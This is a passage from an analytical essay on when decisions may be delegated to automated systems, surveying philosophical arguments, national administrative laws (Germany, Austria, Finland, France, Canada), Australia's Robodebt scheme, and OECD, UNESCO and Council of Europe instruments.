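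Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, bases the argument less on how the machine treats people and more on what the decision-maker owes them. She draws on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. Some decision-makers, such as judges and doctors, already have duties to the person before them. When they face a grave decision, Susienka argues, respect requires someone to appreciate what it means for that person's life and to take responsibility for it. Software cannot do that because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability. A judge who merely reads out a life sentence chosen by a machine therefore wrongs the defendant, even if every expert would have chosen the same sentence.

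Real judges do not always meet this standard. A judge with forty cases to finish in a morning may give each defendant no more thought than a machine would, and a right to a human decision then gives the defendant little beyond a human's presence. But that judge is failing in a duty, and the defendant can complain about it. If the state hands sentencing to software, no one has that duty any more.

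This argument is persuasive for a life sentence but hardly at all for a speeding fine, which nobody expects an official to agonise over. It supports a ban on determinative use for a narrow class of grave decisions, including case (c), and requires nothing for the calculation of child benefit in case (a). It may permit supportive use if the judge makes the conclusion her own, although Susienka doubts that people under pressure to agree with a system will do so. States have heard a similar argument in the debate about autonomous weapons. Greater accuracy does not weaken Susienka's argument, because she already assumes that the machine is right. A machine that was a moral agent might weaken it, but she would still ask whether people may pass their duties to something outside the relationship.

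### The right to decide

Moor distinguished the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but an election gives only one of them the power to do so. He used this to show that computers can be decision-makers even though people choose to use them. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, base an objection to automation on the same distinction.

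Stone and Mittelstadt start from the premise that people are free and equal, so nobody may hold power over them without a justification. Competence does not provide one. You may be much better than your friend at managing money, but that does not entitle you to manage hers. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt ask separately who holds power, how it is used and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how power is used, so even a perfectly fair system can leave open the question of legitimacy, which is about who may hold that power.

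Public acceptance does not settle whether a decision belongs with a person, since the public can be wrong, as it was about Enron and Volkswagen before their misconduct came to light. In 2018, according to Huq, the US city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective system for finding defective water pipes because of community pressure and returned to human decision-making, which led to far fewer being found. That was probably a bad decision, but if the residents' elected government was entitled to make it, the system's better record did not entitle anyone else to overrule the city.

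Automation raises the question of legitimacy when it creates new power or moves existing power to someone else. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a risk score that American courts have used in decisions about detention before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over decisions that had belonged to the state. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that AI needs no new justification if it only works within a system that already coerces people. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a new party or a changed power creates a new relationship, however little the coercion itself changes. That seems right about Northpointe, but it leaves unclear how much power must change before a new justification is needed. A lender that replaces one formula with another presumably does not need a new mandate, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that many existing powers, such as an insurer's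 power to set premiums, are already legitimate.

They then consider what could authorise a new power. One candidate is consent, which has to be informed and voluntary. But people often do not know that a system is judging them, or have no reasonable alternative to it, and poor people tend to have the fewest alternatives. Consent may therefore be enough for minor decisions but not for serious ones. A right to opt out would give people an alternative but would not make the system easier to understand. Another candidate is public reason, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that power must rest on principles no reasonable person would reject. Such principles are too general to determine, for instance, how many people a court may detain needlessly to prevent one crime.

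Stone and Mittelstadt have more hope for democratic authorisation, in which legislatures and regulators set limits and experts make technical choices within them. Insurance already works like this, so politicians would not need to understand every model. Although citizens do not have equal influence in any real democracy, Stone and Mittelstadt argue that legitimacy comes in degrees and that imperfect authorisation is better than none.

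This argument requires the decision-maker to be authorised, but not necessarily to be human. A machine that a legislature has properly authorised could have a better claim to decide than a brilliant expert who appointed himself. In case (d), the grid company's engineers could still design the software, but a publicly accountable body would have to approve the order in which districts lose power. The requirement still applies in full as systems improve, because the right to decide comes from authorisation rather than competence. It is harder to meet when a platform makes decisions about users in many countries, since those users have no common legislature.

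### Someone to blame

When a decision wrongs someone, she can reasonably demand that somebody answer for it. The computer cannot, and if the people involved each have an excuse, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The developer may not have foreseen the error, the operator may have had good reason to trust the system, and the official who applied the output may have had no way to check it.

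Lawmakers can close part of the gap by making the operator liable for every output, much as an employer is liable for what employees do at work. The injured person then recovers her benefit or her money, but she may still find nobody who did anything wrong. If the authorities insist on blaming someone, they may choose whoever worked most closely with the machine. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that human supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for a system they only partly control.

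Responsibility gaps also occur without machines, since large bureaucracies do harm for which no single official is to blame. Moor suggests looking for responsibility among the people who delegated the decision. They have a continuing responsibility to ask what the system is competent to do, how anyone has demonstrated this, and why a machine should decide here rather than a person. An agency head who never asked has done something wrong even if she could not have predicted the particular error. Moor imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided to lay off 20 percent of the staff, when the computer only identified the 20 percent with the least seniority. The person who chose the percentage and the criterion can answer for both.

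The argument therefore supports two conditions. The law must fix in advance who answers for the system's decisions, and that person or body must investigate the system before and during its use. The argument supports a ban only if an operator cannot answer Moor's questions. Better systems mean that fewer people are wronged, but they also make it harder to blame anyone for the errors that remain, because it is reasonable to trust a system that is almost always right.

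### The exceptional case

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as the most powerful example for the other side. The argument is that people deserve a decision on their own circumstances, but a system considers only the information it receives and relies on rules or patterns drawn from other cases. Eventually, a case will depend on something the system has missed. Orwat and colleagues report that a Finnish tribunal reasoned similarly when it found statistics about other people inadequate for assessing one individual's creditworthiness.

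Susienka overstates the point when she writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". A doctor who knows that nine in ten patients with a certain test result have a disease has learned something about the patient in front of her, though not whether this patient is one of the few who don't have it. An official who relies on experience is in the same position, since experience also comes from other people's cases.

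Huq's main objection is that one must count every decision, not only Taylor's. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applications for housing, 50 of them wrongly, and all the applicants appeal. A reviewer corrects 40 of the 50 errors but also reverses 95 of the 950 correct refusals, so the review raises the number of errors from 50 to 105. Huq also expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of a person's case. He is sceptical even of limiting appeals to people whose scores fell just on the wrong side of the line.

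This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, when some are worse than others. The reviewer in the example corrects 40 wrongful refusals but introduces 95 wrongful awards. Leaving aside its cost, the review is worth having if wrongly denying someone a home is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as wrongly awarding one. Many people would accept that ratio for housing. They might not accept it for bail, where a mistaken reversal can release someone who then commits a violent crime. How much human review a principle should require therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

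This argument weakens more than the other four as technology improves. A system that can read an applicant's letter and ask her questions may discover an error in its own records without an official's help. But even when the records are correct, an applicant may meet every condition for refusal although refusing her would defeat the purpose of the rule. Someone must then decide whether to make an exception. More information does not settle who has the authority to do that, which is one reason some national laws restrict the use of automated systems for discretionary decisions. The argument supports requiring that people be able to submit facts the system did not consider to someone with the power to change the result, but it does not justify banning the use of the system for the first decision.

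### Losing influence little by little

An institution could meet all these conditions each time it automated a decision and still end up with hardly any people making decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people influence economies and governments partly because both need human work and cooperation. As AI replaces people, institutions depend on them less and so have less reason to serve human interests. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, and an organisation that refuses to automate may lose to competitors that automate. People could lose much of their influence without any system malfunctioning or anyone choosing that outcome.

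Susienka describes a similar loss in law. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself may begin to ask whether the law is just. Juries have sometimes refused to convict, and some Americans refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. If software applied the law flawlessly, no one would have the chance to refuse. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, Susienka fears that citizens who take no part in decisions will stop feeling responsible for their society and gradually lose the ability to run it.

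People can also misuse the power to refuse. A juror may acquit out of prejudice, and an official may bend a rule for a friend. Huq considered the wider social effects of machine decisions, including their effects on power, and concluded that they do not justify a general right to a human decision. Moor even expected that machines might one day make some of the most humane decisions. The argument is also partly a forecast, and it is hard to say how much influence people lose each time an office automates another task.

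But the argument can hold even if human discretion is not good on average. A society needs some way to notice that its rules have gone wrong, and officials and jurors who apply the rules to real people provide one. This is also a difficulty for Moor, who reserved the choice of basic goals for people, because they will choose badly if they no longer see how those goals affect anyone in practice.

The argument does not directly support banning any particular use, since automating child benefit in case (a) removes almost no influence worth having. The natural remedy is a condition on how much an institution automates in total. Somebody would have to review that total periodically, and the institution would have to keep enough trained people to take decisions back. The argument may also justify reserving for people the few decisions in which a refusal matters most, such as criminal convictions.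 It becomes stronger as systems improve, because each improvement gives an institution a better reason to automate the next decision.

Public opinion may not slow the shift to automated decisions. The Regulatory Review suggests that the preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for government by AI, and Huq thinks that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to the next generation. He takes this as a reason not to base a right on present discomfort. But if people are gradually losing influence, the loss would be harder to notice once that discomfort faded.

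## How do national laws choose which official decisions may be automated?

Administrative law governs how public authorities use their powers, whether or not a decision involves personal data. Several countries have added tests to it for which decisions software may make. Germany's main test is whether the law leaves the authority any choice. Finland and France look at who controls the rules the software applies, while Canada looks at how much harm the decision could do.

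### Two older limits on official power

The English rules against delegating and fettering discretion, which have counterparts elsewhere, help to explain these tests. A statute can permit delegation, but without that permission even a sensible arrangement can be invalid. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board with the power to discipline dock workers let the port manager suspend them. The English Court of Appeal held the suspensions invalid because the law had given that power to the board, which represented both employers and workers.

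Wolswinkel records a possible legal conflict in both Finland and France when an authority buys an automated system from a private firm, because the authority may not give its powers to a private party without a legal basis. Private firms may still help with a public task if an authority controls them and they cannot permit or prohibit anything themselves. A firm that supplies a housing benefit calculator easily meets these conditions, but it is less clear whether a firm does if its model ranks applicants by criteria the authority has never seen.

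In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), a well-known case on fettering, the company had spent more than 4 million pounds on gas cylinders costing about 20 pounds each. The Board refused it an investment grant because the Board's policy excluded items that cost less than 25 pounds. The House of Lords accepted that an authority with many applications to handle may have such a policy, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

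An authority whose software applied the 25-pound limit perfectly would still break this rule if an applicant with a good argument had nobody to put it to. The authority could avoid this by sending unusual cases to an official. Permission from the legislature to use a computer would answer the objection about delegation but not, by itself, the one about fettering, because the authority would still have discretion that it was failing to exercise.

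### Decisions that leave no choice

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act deals with both objections. It took effect on 1 January 2017 as part of a tax procedure reform, according to Ludwigs and Velling. Under this section, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An administrative act is a binding ruling on a particular case, such as a demand for a fee.

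In German law, an authority has discretion if, for example, it may order the owner of an illegal building to demolish it but does not have to. It has a margin of assessment when it must judge whether the facts meet the law's conditions and the courts accept that they cannot fully repeat that judgment, as with the marks in a state examination.

Germany's rule against automating decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment does not exclude every decision that requires judgment. German trade law obliges an authority to close a business if the owner is unreliable, and the courts fully review whether the owner is. The authority therefore has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, although someone clearly has to judge the owner's conduct. The only barrier to automating this decision is the requirement that a legal provision authorize the automation.

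Such provisions tend to concern routine matters. For example, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern) lets regional broadcasters issue fully automated notices about the broadcasting fee, and repeats the ban on automating decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment. Most German states have copied section 35a into their own law (Guckelberger 2024, *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*). The test is looser in tax and social security law, where the authority itself chooses whether to automate and may do so fully if it has no reason to have an official handle the individual case.

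The interior ministry wants to extend that approach to federal administration generally. Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* describes a draft under which each authority could decide for itself to issue fully automated acts, including with AI, and would no longer need a specific law for each use. An official would still have to handle cases that strongly affect fundamental rights or require complex balancing, and those in which the applicant gives good reasons for a closer look. The ministry expects the whole reform to save the administration 226 million euros a year at first. The cabinet was due to consider the draft on 2 December. Section 35a applies unless parliament changes it.

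Austria's general procedure law required a human to approve every decision, which ruled out full automation, according to the notes to the government's bill published by Parlament Österreich. On 23 September 2026 the National Council, the lower house, voted to let authorities issue fully automated written decisions. The new section 18a allows both rule-based systems and AI (Cornelißen 2026, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*). The upper house still had to approve the law, which observers regarded as a formality.

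The Austrian government is to list by regulation the subjects suitable for automated decisions. In APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), a parliamentary press release, the responsible state secretary says that only mass decisions qualify, such as those on similar grant applications, not individual building permits. A ministry official added that AI would not weigh evidence. The authority must test the system, keep checking that the system's decisions are lawful and be able to intervene at any time.

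The most original safeguard is the right to object to an automated decision within two weeks without giving reasons (APA-OTS, *Verfassungsausschuss beschließt umfassende Verwaltungsreform*, 2026). The objection cancels the decision, and an official decides the case afresh. Objecting is much easier than appealing because the person does not have to find the system's mistake, but the right does not help people who fail to open the letter within the two weeks.

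Both reforms change who chooses which decisions to automate. Under section 35a, each kind of decision can be automated only if a law allows it. The German draft would instead leave the choice to the authority that stands to save money. Austria leaves it to the government, within limits that depend partly on assurances ministers and officials gave in parliament.

### Rules that a person wrote or approved

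Finland had no general law on automated official decisions when it answered the Council of Europe's questionnaire in 2022. New provisions in its Administrative Procedure Act took effect on 1 May 2023. An authority may now decide a matter automatically if, in its prior judgment, nothing in the matter requires individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For instance, an official could decide whether a medical report shows that an applicant is unable to work, and software could then calculate the benefit and issue the decision.

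Finnish law divides a decision into parts, whereas section 35a of the German act treats it as a whole. Under the Finnish approach, a benefit decision that involves one difficult judgment and ten simple calculations can be partly automated. Because the authority sorts the parts itself and in advance, it risks overlooking one that requires judgment.

The software must also follow rules that a person drew up beforehand from the applicable law. A learned model cannot make the decision under this provision, however accurate it is, because nobody wrote its rules. The person concerned must be able to ask the authority for a corrected decision free of charge, unless the original decision gave her what she asked for and nobody else is a party. Finland's law on public information management separately requires the authority to document and test the system and to adopt a formal decision before putting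 it into use, so that identifiable officials answer for it.

France reached a similar position through its constitution. In 2018 parliament passed a law that let the administration make individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged it, arguing in part that the government would give up its power to make rules. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French laws are constitutional, rejected this argument in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. It reasoned that the algorithm would apply rules and criteria the controller had defined in advance, and that the law allowed the administration to apply only rules in force.

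The council upheld the law on several conditions. The administration must tell the person that it used an algorithm and explain its main features on request. If doing so would reveal a legally protected secret, the administration may not rely on the algorithm alone. The controller must also understand the system and its changes well enough to explain in detail how the system treated the person. The council concluded that an algorithm may not be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision if it can revise its own rules without the controller's control and approval.

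That condition excludes less than the Finnish one. If an authority trains a model on past cases, approves it and then leaves it unchanged while in use, the ban on self-revision does not exclude it. The duty to explain might exclude it, because the authority may be unable to say in detail why the model refused a particular applicant. A retrained model would need fresh approval, but that means little if the person approving it cannot tell what has changed.

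French legislation specifies what the administration must explain. According to Wolswinkel, a person can request information on how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, the data used and their sources, the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights as applied to her, and the operations carried out. Since July 2020, a decision made by algorithm alone has been void if it does not state that an algorithm was used. The administration may not decide an appeal by algorithm alone, so a person must review the case at that stage.

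### Decisions that could do serious harm

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system. The score on this questionnaire places the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any effect is brief and reversible. Level II effects are moderate and likely to be reversible, Level III effects are high and difficult to reverse, and Level IV effects are very high and irreversible. Relevant effects include those on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems.

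At Levels I and II, the system may decide without a person's direct involvement. From Level III upwards, a person must make the final decision. Applying this test doesn't require a theory of discretion, because the level depends on how seriously the decision affects people. A decision that follows mechanically from the law can reach Level III if it makes someone lose their home, and a decision that involves some judgment can stay at Level I if its effects are minor.

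A weakness of the scoring is that safeguards can move a system to a lower impact level. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the available points for safeguards may deduct 15 percent from its impact score. A system that scores 55 percent would then drop to about 47 percent, moving from Level III to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Consultation and testing may make errors rarer, but they do not reduce the harm of an error such as wrongly taking someone's home.

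Canada has revised the directive several times. In 2023 it extended the directive to systems that departments use internally, for example to manage staff. It updated the directive again in June 2025 and gave departments until June 2026 to bring existing systems into compliance with the new requirements. The directive is a government policy rather than a statute, so a department that breaks it answers mainly to the rest of the government.

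### Australia's Robodebt scheme

None of these tests would necessarily have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the worst failures of automated administration, whose software did little more than simple arithmetic. Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the earnings that people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not explain the difference, the system spread the annual income evenly over the period and treated the average as the person's actual income.

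Suppose a woman earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half a year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The system divides her annual income of 26,000 dollars by 26 and counts 1,000 dollars as her income for every fortnight, including those in which she had none. It then issues a demand for her to repay benefits to which she was fully entitled. The calculation is accurate only for people whose income never changes, which is seldom true of people who need unemployment benefit for part of a year.

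The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. The government had to establish a debt before it could recover one, but it asked recipients to disprove the average, sometimes with payslips several years old. In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student whose tax refund it had seized. The Federal Court declared that the information the decision-maker had could not have shown that she owed the debt.

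In 2021, the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from about 381,000 of them. The settlement added 112 million dollars to the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million.

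The scheme would have met both conditions of Germany's section 35a, because working out a debt involved no discretion and Australian social security law already let the responsible official use computer programs to make decisions. People had written the rule, as Finnish law requires. The rule could be explained and did not revise itself, so it would have passed the French test too. Under the Canadian directive, a demand for thousands of dollars from a poor person might have been serious enough to require a human decision. But an official who had only the person's averaged income could not have established the debt either.

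The system lacked the fact on which the decision legally depended, the person's income in each fortnight. A test for delegation must therefore consider whether the system has the evidence it needs, as well as whether the decision involves choice. German law partly does this. In addition to section 35a, the procedure act requires an authority that uses automatic means to consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automatic procedure would not have found. That would have helped people who replied with payslips, but not those who never saw the letter.

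Automation was only partly to blame. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Officials went ahead anyway, and they might have disregarded a rule on automated decisions just as they disregarded social security law. Automation mattered because it removed the staff who used to check each discrepancy, which let the government repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times at little cost.

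The commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, people would have a clear route to review, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also wanted a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness and fairness.

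Australia has enacted only parts of this. A 2024 administrative review law revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors the system for challenging government decisions, as the commission had proposed. A privacy law of the same year requires organisations, from 10 December 2026, to state in their privacy policies which significant decisions they make or substantially support with computer programs that use personal information. This requirement would have meant disclosing Robodebt in a privacy policy, but would not in itself have stopped the demands for money. The government began consulting on the general framework in November 2024 but had not legislated by mid-2025.

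### From a survey of 24 states to a handbook

A minority of countries have special rules. Wolswinkel compiled answers from 24 of the Council of Europe's then 47 member states for its comparative study. Nine had legislation on automated administrative decisions, and 20 reported no court rulings on the subject. These figures give only a rough picture. Justice ministries or similar departments supplied the answers, and they did not always know what other authorities were doing. The Netherlands did not reply, so the answers left out a well-known Dutch judgment of 2020 against SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud.

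Some of the rules in the study are simpler than Germany's or France's. Poland automates a visa decision only if the visa is granted, and an official takes part in every refusal. Latvia allows only the minimum fine for an offence recorded by technical means, because a device can capture little about the circumstances. Norway often bars automation where the law calls for discretion, unless the law in practice leaves no room for doubt. Sweden's procedure act, by contrast, states that an authority may make decisions automatically and applies the same requirements to them as to any other decision.

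Courts in countries without legislation on automation have applied general legal principles. A Czech authority had to use a particular program to decide on benefits, but the courts held that it still owed the applicant adequate reasons. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that an authority cannot excuse a breach of the law on the grounds that a system made the decision and that people could hardly contest it. These rulings suggest that a state can correct some automated decisions without a law on automation, but they do not establish beforehand which decisions an authority should not automate.

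The study was meant to prepare a new edition of the Council of Europe's handbook *The Administration and You*. According to the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, a working group met four times between November 2022 and September 2023, and the responsible committee adopted the third edition in December 2023. The committee also plans to study whether policing, justice and border control need a separate instrument.

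The handbook turns the rule about discretion into advice that authorities should generally avoid fully automating discretionary powers and have public officials exercise them instead. The word "generally" makes this weaker than section 35a but easier to accept for a country like Sweden, which has no such ban. The handbook also advises authorities deciding whether full automation is appropriate to consider whether meaningful involvement by a competent official would make the result more proportionate.

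The handbook also advises that if an algorithm cannot take account of someone's facts and arguments, the authority should offer the person another way to present them. This addresses the concern that a system may miss what is unusual about a case. It also says that people should be able to ask for a human decision or a human review when a decision significantly affects their rights or interests. An authority could follow that advice by offering only human review, leaving every first decision to software.

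The Council of Europe's handbook accepts that software which merely establishes a fact may have no significant impact, as long as it does not encroach on fundamental rights. Its example is a sensor that detects wild animals near a road and temporarily lowers the speed limit. Robodebt was also meant to establish a fact, but a person's debt depended on it. The exception for fundamental rights makes the advice sound, but an authority could easily interpret the advice too broadly.

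The handbook is broader than most national rules. It covers companies as well as people, and private bodies that hold public powers. But it has limited legal weight. Each principle is based on texts that the member states' governments adopted, such as a 2007 recommendation on good administration. The advice on algorithms is mostly commentary on those principles, and the handbook treats the underlying texts as authoritative.

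### Which tests could travel

The German distinction between discretion and a margin of assessment would be hard for other countries to adopt, because it depends on how closely German courts review official judgments. In a country whose courts defer more to officials, many more decisions would involve such a margin, so the same wording would allow much less automation. Norway's version is easier to adopt, since any lawyer can ask whether the law leaves room for doubt in practice. But that test has to apply to the facts as well as to the law, or it would permit Robodebt.

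Wherever officials have only the powers that the law gives them, they need some form of legal basis to automate decisions. States differ over how specific that basis must be. Sweden covers all authorities in a single sentence, while Germany uses separate provisions. An international principle could require a public decision to automate, made by a body entitled to make it, and let each state choose between a statute and a regulation. The principle would not apply to private firms, because they need no statute to refuse a customer.

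Canada's levels of harm would suit both public and private decisions in almost any legal system, but someone outside the department or company would need to check the level assigned, since an operator has an interest in a low one. Other countries could also adopt the French ban on systems that revise their own rules, because checking whether a system changes in use requires no knowledge of French law. Finland's requirement that a person write the rules is equally clear, but a country that already relies on learned models might reject it.

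Poland's practice of automating only favourable decisions may be the easiest to copy, but a decision that favours one person can harm another. For example, a building permit may allow an owner to block a neighbour's light. Finland's exception for favourable decisions avoids this problem because it applies only if no other party is involved. A subtler problem with Poland's practice is that an official who sees only the applications the software did not approve may begin to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

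Most of these tests were made for individual decisions by public authorities and would not cover the power cuts in case (d). Section 35a governs rulings on particular cases, and the Canadian directive binds only federal departments. The handbook could apply if the grid company holds public powers, but would give the company little help in choosing between two districts. Ranking the districts involves much discretion, which under the German test is a reason not to automate it, but the grid may fail before an official decides.

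## What do general international texts say about delegating decisions?

International texts on AI and algorithms are mostly broader than the national tests for automating official decisions. Several cover companies and groups, as well as systems that use no personal data. But most of their provisions concern how people should build and run a system once someone has decided to use it. These might improve the software that ranks districts for a power cut in case (d), but they do not help the grid company decide whether to use software for the ranking.

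When work on a European AI treaty began, Mantelero (2020) listed "when should an AI system make a decision?" among the questions that required a fresh look at existing law. His study for the committee preparing the treaty, *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments*, also warned that human oversight, transparency and accountability are abstract until someone works out what they require in a particular field.

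### The OECD and UNESCO

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are part of a recommendation, so they are not legally binding on the governments that adhere to them. The 2019 version called for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", while the 2024 version instead mentions "human agency and oversight". "Determination" suggests that a person makes the decision, whereas "oversight" may only mean that a person watches a system make it. The older phrase was just an example of a safeguard and hardly a strict rule, but the revision moved the text further from a rule about delegation.

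The other relevant OECD principles concern systems already in use. People harmed by a system should get information that lets them challenge its output, and someone should be able to override the system or shut it down if it threatens to cause undue harm.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, goes further in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. It is not binding either, but states are expected to report on how they have applied it. Anyone who chooses to use AI should be able to show that the method is proportionate to a legitimate aim, respects human rights, suits the context and has a sound scientific basis. If a decision is hard to reverse or may involve life and death, "final human determination should apply". In case (c), a court could therefore consult a risk score before removing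 a child from a family, but a person would have to make the final decision.

A later paragraph deals with delegation directly. People may rely on AI because it is effective, and they decide whether to cede control "in limited contexts". The paragraph ends, "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The words "as a rule" allow for devices that must act faster than a person can, such as a car's automatic emergency brake. But the recommendation does not list the exceptions, so an operator who merely finds human decisions too slow or expensive could also claim one.

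It is also unclear what counts as a life and death decision. A power cut in case (d) may kill someone, but the software chooses between districts, not patients. If the rule applies to any decision that could lead to a death, it covers traffic lights and ambulance dispatch. A rule limited to decisions about whether a particular person lives would cover little beyond weapons and intensive care.

### A European test for refusing a system

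The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020) is also soft law, but it contains a clearer test. It deals with "algorithmic systems", including those that do not learn, and recognises that a system can harm people's rights without using personal data. It therefore covers the child benefit calculation in case (a) and the power cuts in case (d), and would also cover a scheme like Australia's Robodebt.

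Governments should require that a system be refused if deploying it creates high risks of irreversible damage, or if it is so opaque that "human control and oversight become impractical". No public authority should use a system if an impact assessment has found significant risks to human rights that nobody can mitigate.

The first ground resembles the highest impact level in Canada's directive, but it requires governments to do without the system, while Canada requires a person to make the final decision. That can be too strict. If the software chooses the wrong district, someone may die, but without the software the whole grid might fail and kill many more. A sensible government would compare the risks of using the system with the risks of not using it. The Council of Europe advises governments to test systems in public services against other options, but it does not make this comparison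 part of the ground for refusal.

The recommendation also advises letting affected individuals and groups contest a decision and obtain a non-automated one. Nobody may waive this right, so a lender could not remove it in its terms of service. Including groups helps the residents of a district, who have no obvious remedy under Article 22 of the GDPR. A new decision is of limited use to them after a power cut, though it could change the ranking for the next shortage.

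Under the recommendation, governments should support public debates about which areas of public services "may not be determined, decided or optimised through algorithmic systems". The recommendation itself reserves no decisions for people. The word "optimised" could extend the debates to supportive uses, such as software that ranks which families child protection workers should visit first. Such a debate would give the resulting list some of the democratic authority that Stone and Mittelstadt look for, but two countries could hold equally serious debates and reserve quite different decisions.

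The Council of Europe also wants assessments of high-risk systems to consider how those systems may transform institutions. Few other provisions in these texts address the gradual loss of human influence.

In 2021 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration on computer-assisted and AI-enabled decisions about social services. According to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopts declaration on AI-enabled social services*, it calls for human oversight to prevent errors in granting and withdrawing benefits, and for arrangements to protect vulnerable people from serious or irreparable harm such as homelessness. An authority could follow this by suspending automated repayment demands whenever a claimant at risk of eviction disputes one. Software could still make every first decision, because the declaration contains no test for which decisions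 may be delegated.

### A treaty awaiting ratification

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with those three values. Non-European states, including the United States, Japan and Australia, took part in negotiating it.

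The treaty is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe member states, five other states and the EU. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

Five signatories must ratify before the treaty takes effect, and at least three of them must be member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified but isn't a member state, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 March 2027, for example, the treaty would take effect on 1 July.

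Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but governments have so far mainly used it to show support for a cause. Signing improves their reputation and requires little of them, but ratifying may require a vote in parliament and new legislation. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of its parties would begin to interpret it and monitor compliance. The law of treaties already forbids signatories to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before they ratify it. Merely automating one more kind of decision seems unlikely to breach that rule.

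### What the Convention covers

The Convention applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whether or not they use personal data. It directly covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, each party must address the risks but may choose between applying the treaty's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe (2024) accepts in its explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, that these measures may be voluntary. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negotiating the treaty within the Council of Europe affected how it covers public and private actors.

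Parties can therefore have quite different duties. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Once all three are bound, a bank's credit score would come under the treaty's principles in Norway, but in Ukraine it would depend on which other measures the government considered appropriate.

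The treaty does not cover matters of national defence, and parties need not apply it to AI that protects their national security. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The Council of Europe took the treaty's definition of AI from the OECD. Like the AI Act's definition, it is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, which excludes another large group of systems. The child benefit calculation in case (a) is therefore probably outside the treaty, as Robodebt would have been.

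### Oversight, remedies and bans

Article 8 of the Convention obliges parties to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. It does not specifically require human oversight. The Council of Europe encourages parties to include human oversight, but it also lists audits, regulators and technical standards as examples of oversight. A government could probably comply by having an agency inspect a system once a year, even if the system decided every case alone.

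Article 14, on remedies, is more useful to an affected person. It requires parties to ensure that people have enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system that could significantly affect human rights. This covers much of the use of AI to support human decisions. In case (c), parents could learn about a risk score that substantially informed the judge's decision, even though she did not follow it automatically. However, parties need only provide remedies that their international obligations already require, in ways consistent with their own legal systems.

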